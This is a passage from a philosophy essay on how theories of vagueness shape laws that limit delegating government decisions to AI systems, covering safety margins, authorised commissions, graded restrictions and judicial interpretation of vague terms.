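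The delegation series shows how large that dependence can be. Some philosophers think supervaluationists should have zero confidence both in a borderline statement and in its negation. A supervaluationist who multiplied the loss of 100 by her zero confidence that there was a catastrophe would expect no loss from the borderline states, and with a benefit of 4 she would go to state 59. But she could also describe the stakes as a good worth 100 that people keep as long as there is no catastrophe. She would then multiply that good by her zero confidence that there was no catastrophe, count all of it as lost at state 41, and stop at state 40. With ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1, the two descriptions always lead to the same choice.

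Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, argue that the leading views about choice under moral uncertainty cannot handle people who give some credence to an indeterminate theory of value. They propose instead that the permissible options are those that maximise expected utility relative to permissible preferences. If people could permissibly adopt the preferences that go with any one sharpening, this proposal would allow the same wide range of stopping places as Caprice.

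We may not need to choose one theory for every purpose. Mosdell (2015), in *When to think like an epistemicist*, defends the sharp lines of epistemicism as a product of good practical reasoning. He thinks nothing in reality forces these lines on us, and that people need practical principles to apply classical logic to a situation that seems vague. Some practices need degrees, while others, such as line calls in tennis, need people to reason as if there were a sharp line. An umpire has to call the ball in or out because the players can't split the point.

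Mosdell's argument suggests that a parliament could reason with a sharp line about whether an AI system may order air strikes and with degrees about how many benefit claims people check by hand, without contradicting itself about the nature of vagueness. It has to vote yes or no on the air strikes, and officers need to know which answer is in force. But it can gradually raise or lower the number of claims that people check.

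### Three kinds of limit

**A safety margin** is the natural policy for someone who thinks there is a dangerous line that nobody can find. Hunt (2016), in *What the Epistemic Account of Vagueness Means for Legal Interpretation*, describes a similar approach that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested for laws requiring bystanders to rescue people. Some rescues clearly involve no unreasonable risk or cost, others clearly do, and many lie in between. Feinberg would hold nobody liable for failing to attempt a rescue in the middle group, and would let juries decide where reasonable doubts begin. Hunt calls this a perfectly good practical answer, although it does not explain higher-order vagueness.

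Caution can mean permitting the doubtful cases or forbidding them, depending on which mistake is worse. Feinberg wants to avoid punishing people who may not deserve it, so he permits the doubtful cases. With delegation to AI, the worse mistake is probably a permanent loss of human influence, so a cautious law would forbid delegation in doubtful cases.

The size of the margin depends on the stakes. The epistemicist who expected the line near the middle went five states into the penumbra when the loss from a catastrophe was 100. If the loss were 1,000, even the first step would have an expected loss of 10, and she would stop at state 40 whether the benefit of a step was 4 or 6. The margin also has to cover errors in measurement. Whichever theory of vagueness is correct, a parliament that could misjudge its position by three states would have to aim for state 37 to be sure of not passing state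 40.

**An authorised body** suits the supervaluationist view that usage allows several cut-offs. Parliament could forbid any transfer that endangered meaningful human influence and appoint a commission to decide the unclear cases. Weber gives the example of a state that wants to limit a toxic chemical before scientists know how much is safe. A law against releasing "a dangerous amount" makes the intention clear at once, restricts the clearest abuses and leaves the exact figure for later. The commission would have to follow its own precedents, since each ruling excludes some of the remaining cut-offs.

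The commission would also have to be careful about what it asserted. In *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, Lanius discusses and rejects Sorensen's claim that judges systematically lie when they decide borderline cases. The commission could in any case avoid that accusation by announcing that state 50 would count as a catastrophe for legal purposes, rather than claiming to have discovered that it was one.

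**Restrictions that tighten by degrees** fit the degree theory. The law might require officials to recheck 5% of AI decisions in state 41, half in state 50 and 95% in state 59. No single step would then make a large legal difference, so ministries would gain less from arguing about which side of a line they were on. Weber cites the legal scholar Adam Kolber, who argues for making law less all-or-nothing.

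Gradual restrictions may not stop further transfers, though. Suppose a ministry had to pay a charge of 5 for each further transfer, equal to the expected harm. It would stay in state 40 if each transfer was worth 4, but continue to state 60 if each was worth 6. The rechecking could also become a formality if officials no longer had the skill to notice mistakes.

None of these policies requires the theory it fits best. An epistemicist could support the charge, because she too calculates that expected loss rises with each step. A degree theorist might want a commission to set the percentages, and also a margin of safety if he cared more about clearly keeping influence than about the benefits of delegation.

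### Whether the theory matters to a judge

Several philosophers of law think that people who must decide borderline cases can ignore theories of vagueness. Schiffer (2001), in *A Little Help from Your Friends?*, expected to apply his own account of vague language to the courts' problems, but concluded that such theories, "even if true, have nothing to offer" them. In his view, legal theorists need only a few platitudes about vagueness that nearly all sides accept.

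Kent Greenawalt replied that a judge's theory might affect her method. A judge who thinks a difficult question has no correct answer may soon turn to considerations outside the law, while one who thinks there is always a correct answer may keep studying the legal materials. Schiffer (2015), in *Philosophical and Jurisprudential Issues of Vagueness*, finds this unconvincing. Until they know that a case is borderline, both judges have the same reason to look for a clear answer. Once they know, it would be irrational for the second judge to keep looking, because on her own view nobody can find the answer, so both have to decide on other grounds.

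Soames (2012) disagrees. In *Vagueness and the Law*, he tests epistemicism against the theory that vague words are only partly defined, so there is no fact about whether they apply in borderline cases. He uses H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, and supposes that a skateboard is a borderline vehicle. One town's council made the rule because of pollution from cars and motorcycles, while another town's council made it because crowded paths had led to accidents. It seems sensible for a judge to allow skateboards in the first town and forbid them in the second.

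If the meaning of "vehicle" leaves skateboards undecided, the judge can follow the purpose of each rule. The councils benefit from using a vague word because it leaves hard cases to someone who will know more about the circumstances. According to Soames, epistemicists cannot explain this benefit. On their view, a skateboard already is or is not a vehicle, and a judge faithful to the law must first try to respect that hidden fact. Soames thinks skateboards are more like clear vehicles than clear non-vehicles, so they probably are vehicles. The judge would then have to forbid them in both towns.

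Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, answers with the epistemicists' own account of meaning. Epistemicists hold that usage fixes a word's boundary in ways nobody can trace, and people's purposes in using the word may be part of that usage. For all anyone knows, a council that wanted to prevent accidents used "vehicle" in a sense that covers skateboards, while a council that wanted cleaner air did not. The purpose of each rule is then evidence of what "vehicle" covers in that rule, so an epistemicist judge can reach different verdicts in the two towns.

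Weber adds that judges are better placed than councils mainly because they know what the situation requires. That advantage would remain even if "vehicle" had the same borderline cases in every town. He also denies that a skateboard's resemblance to things that are clearly vehicles makes it probably a vehicle, for the same reason that he rejects equal probabilities in the raves case.

Silk separates theories of vagueness from theories of law. He describes a legal system in which "vehicle" has a precise but unknowable meaning, but judges may treat a true borderline case as falling on either side. Their ruling changes the word's precise meaning from then on. An epistemicist can therefore accept that a case has no single right legal answer. Contextualism is often associated with judicial freedom, but Silk also describes a system for contextualists in which judges have very little, because they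 must assume that the original context fixed one exact standard and may not appeal to independent moral considerations.

Silk compares rulings of the first kind to a change of vocabulary. If people used "leg" to mean only a tail, the sentence "horses have one leg" would become true, but horses would still have four legs. Similarly, a commission that ruled state 55 safe might change the legal meaning of "catastrophe", but it would not restore anyone's lost influence.

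Hunt thinks epistemicism does place demands on legal interpretation. Judges who accept it must treat every vague statement as either true or false, and attribute any difficulty in deciding which to their own ignorance. He argues that this must sometimes include ignorance of moral and political considerations, as well as of how people use words. His epistemicist judges are therefore closer to Silk's, since they too may have to consider what a law is for.

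Raffman argues in *Vagueness in Law* (2016) that when courts have to separate cases that differ only slightly, the difficulty comes from the relationship between law and things that vary continuously, not from language. If she is right, a parliament that replaced "meaningful influence" with an exact percentage would face the same difficulty.

Schiffer has since found one way that philosophical work on vagueness bears on interpretation. The range of borderline cases can shift from one use of a word to another, and speakers do not know exactly what that range is. A lawyer whose firm is at Park Avenue and 60th Street in New York very likely counts as working in Midtown, but someone with an elegant apartment at the same corner may not count as living in Midtown. Likewise, "meaningful influence" could have somewhat different ranges of borderline cases in a law passed in state 10 and one passed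 in state 45. The earlier law could reduce this shift by listing specific powers that people must keep, such as the power to dismiss the government. This advice does not depend on any of the three theories.

### The differences that remain

The replies seem to answer Soames's objection to epistemicism. Epistemicists can also have good reasons to leave hard cases to later decision-makers. The more serious problem for delegation is that they may have less power. A judge who hears a skateboard case next year will know more than the council did and have the same authority, but a commission that decides in state 55 may know more than a parliament in state 40 and have no way to enforce its ruling. Whichever theory of vagueness is correct, lawmakers have reason to settle some of the hard cases early, while people can still act on the answer.

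Schiffer and Weber are more persuasive about judges than about parliaments. A judge must decide the case at hand and cannot avoid the risk of a mistake by declining to rule, but a parliament chooses how far to delegate, so it can reduce the risk if there is one. Weber holds that not knowing where a boundary lies is equivalent in practice to assuming that there is none. If the loss is all-or-nothing, the choice between states 40 and 50 is a counterexample, because the risk-averse epistemicist refuses a gamble that the degree theorist does not think he faces. If value declines smoothly, this difference disappears, and Weber is right about the choice.

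The wide range of stopping places comes from Caprice, a decision rule, and a supervaluationist can reject that rule and stop at state 40. This fits Silk's argument that a theory of vagueness has practical implications only when combined with separate norms. The theory still affects which norms make sense. If there is a hidden fact about whether state 50 is a catastrophe, it is natural to estimate the probability that it is one and take precautions. A supervaluationist who wanted to do the same would first have to explain what they were estimating the probability of.

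Facts about causes could remove even these disagreements. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, points out that every plausible solution to the paradox undermines a slippery-slope argument that relies only on the smallness of each step. Respectable versions rely on evidence about what one step is likely to lead to. Suppose researchers found that a country which entered state 41 would lose the ability to refuse further transfers, and competition would carry it to state 60. The parliament would then have to choose between staying in state 40 and going to state 60. If the benefit is 4 per step, staying is better on every sharpening, every possible position of the hidden line and every assignment of degrees. If it is 6, going to state 60 is better on all of them. The supervaluationist's twenty stopping places would no longer be available, and the parliament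 would have more reason to check its estimates of the costs and benefits than to consider further arguments about vagueness.
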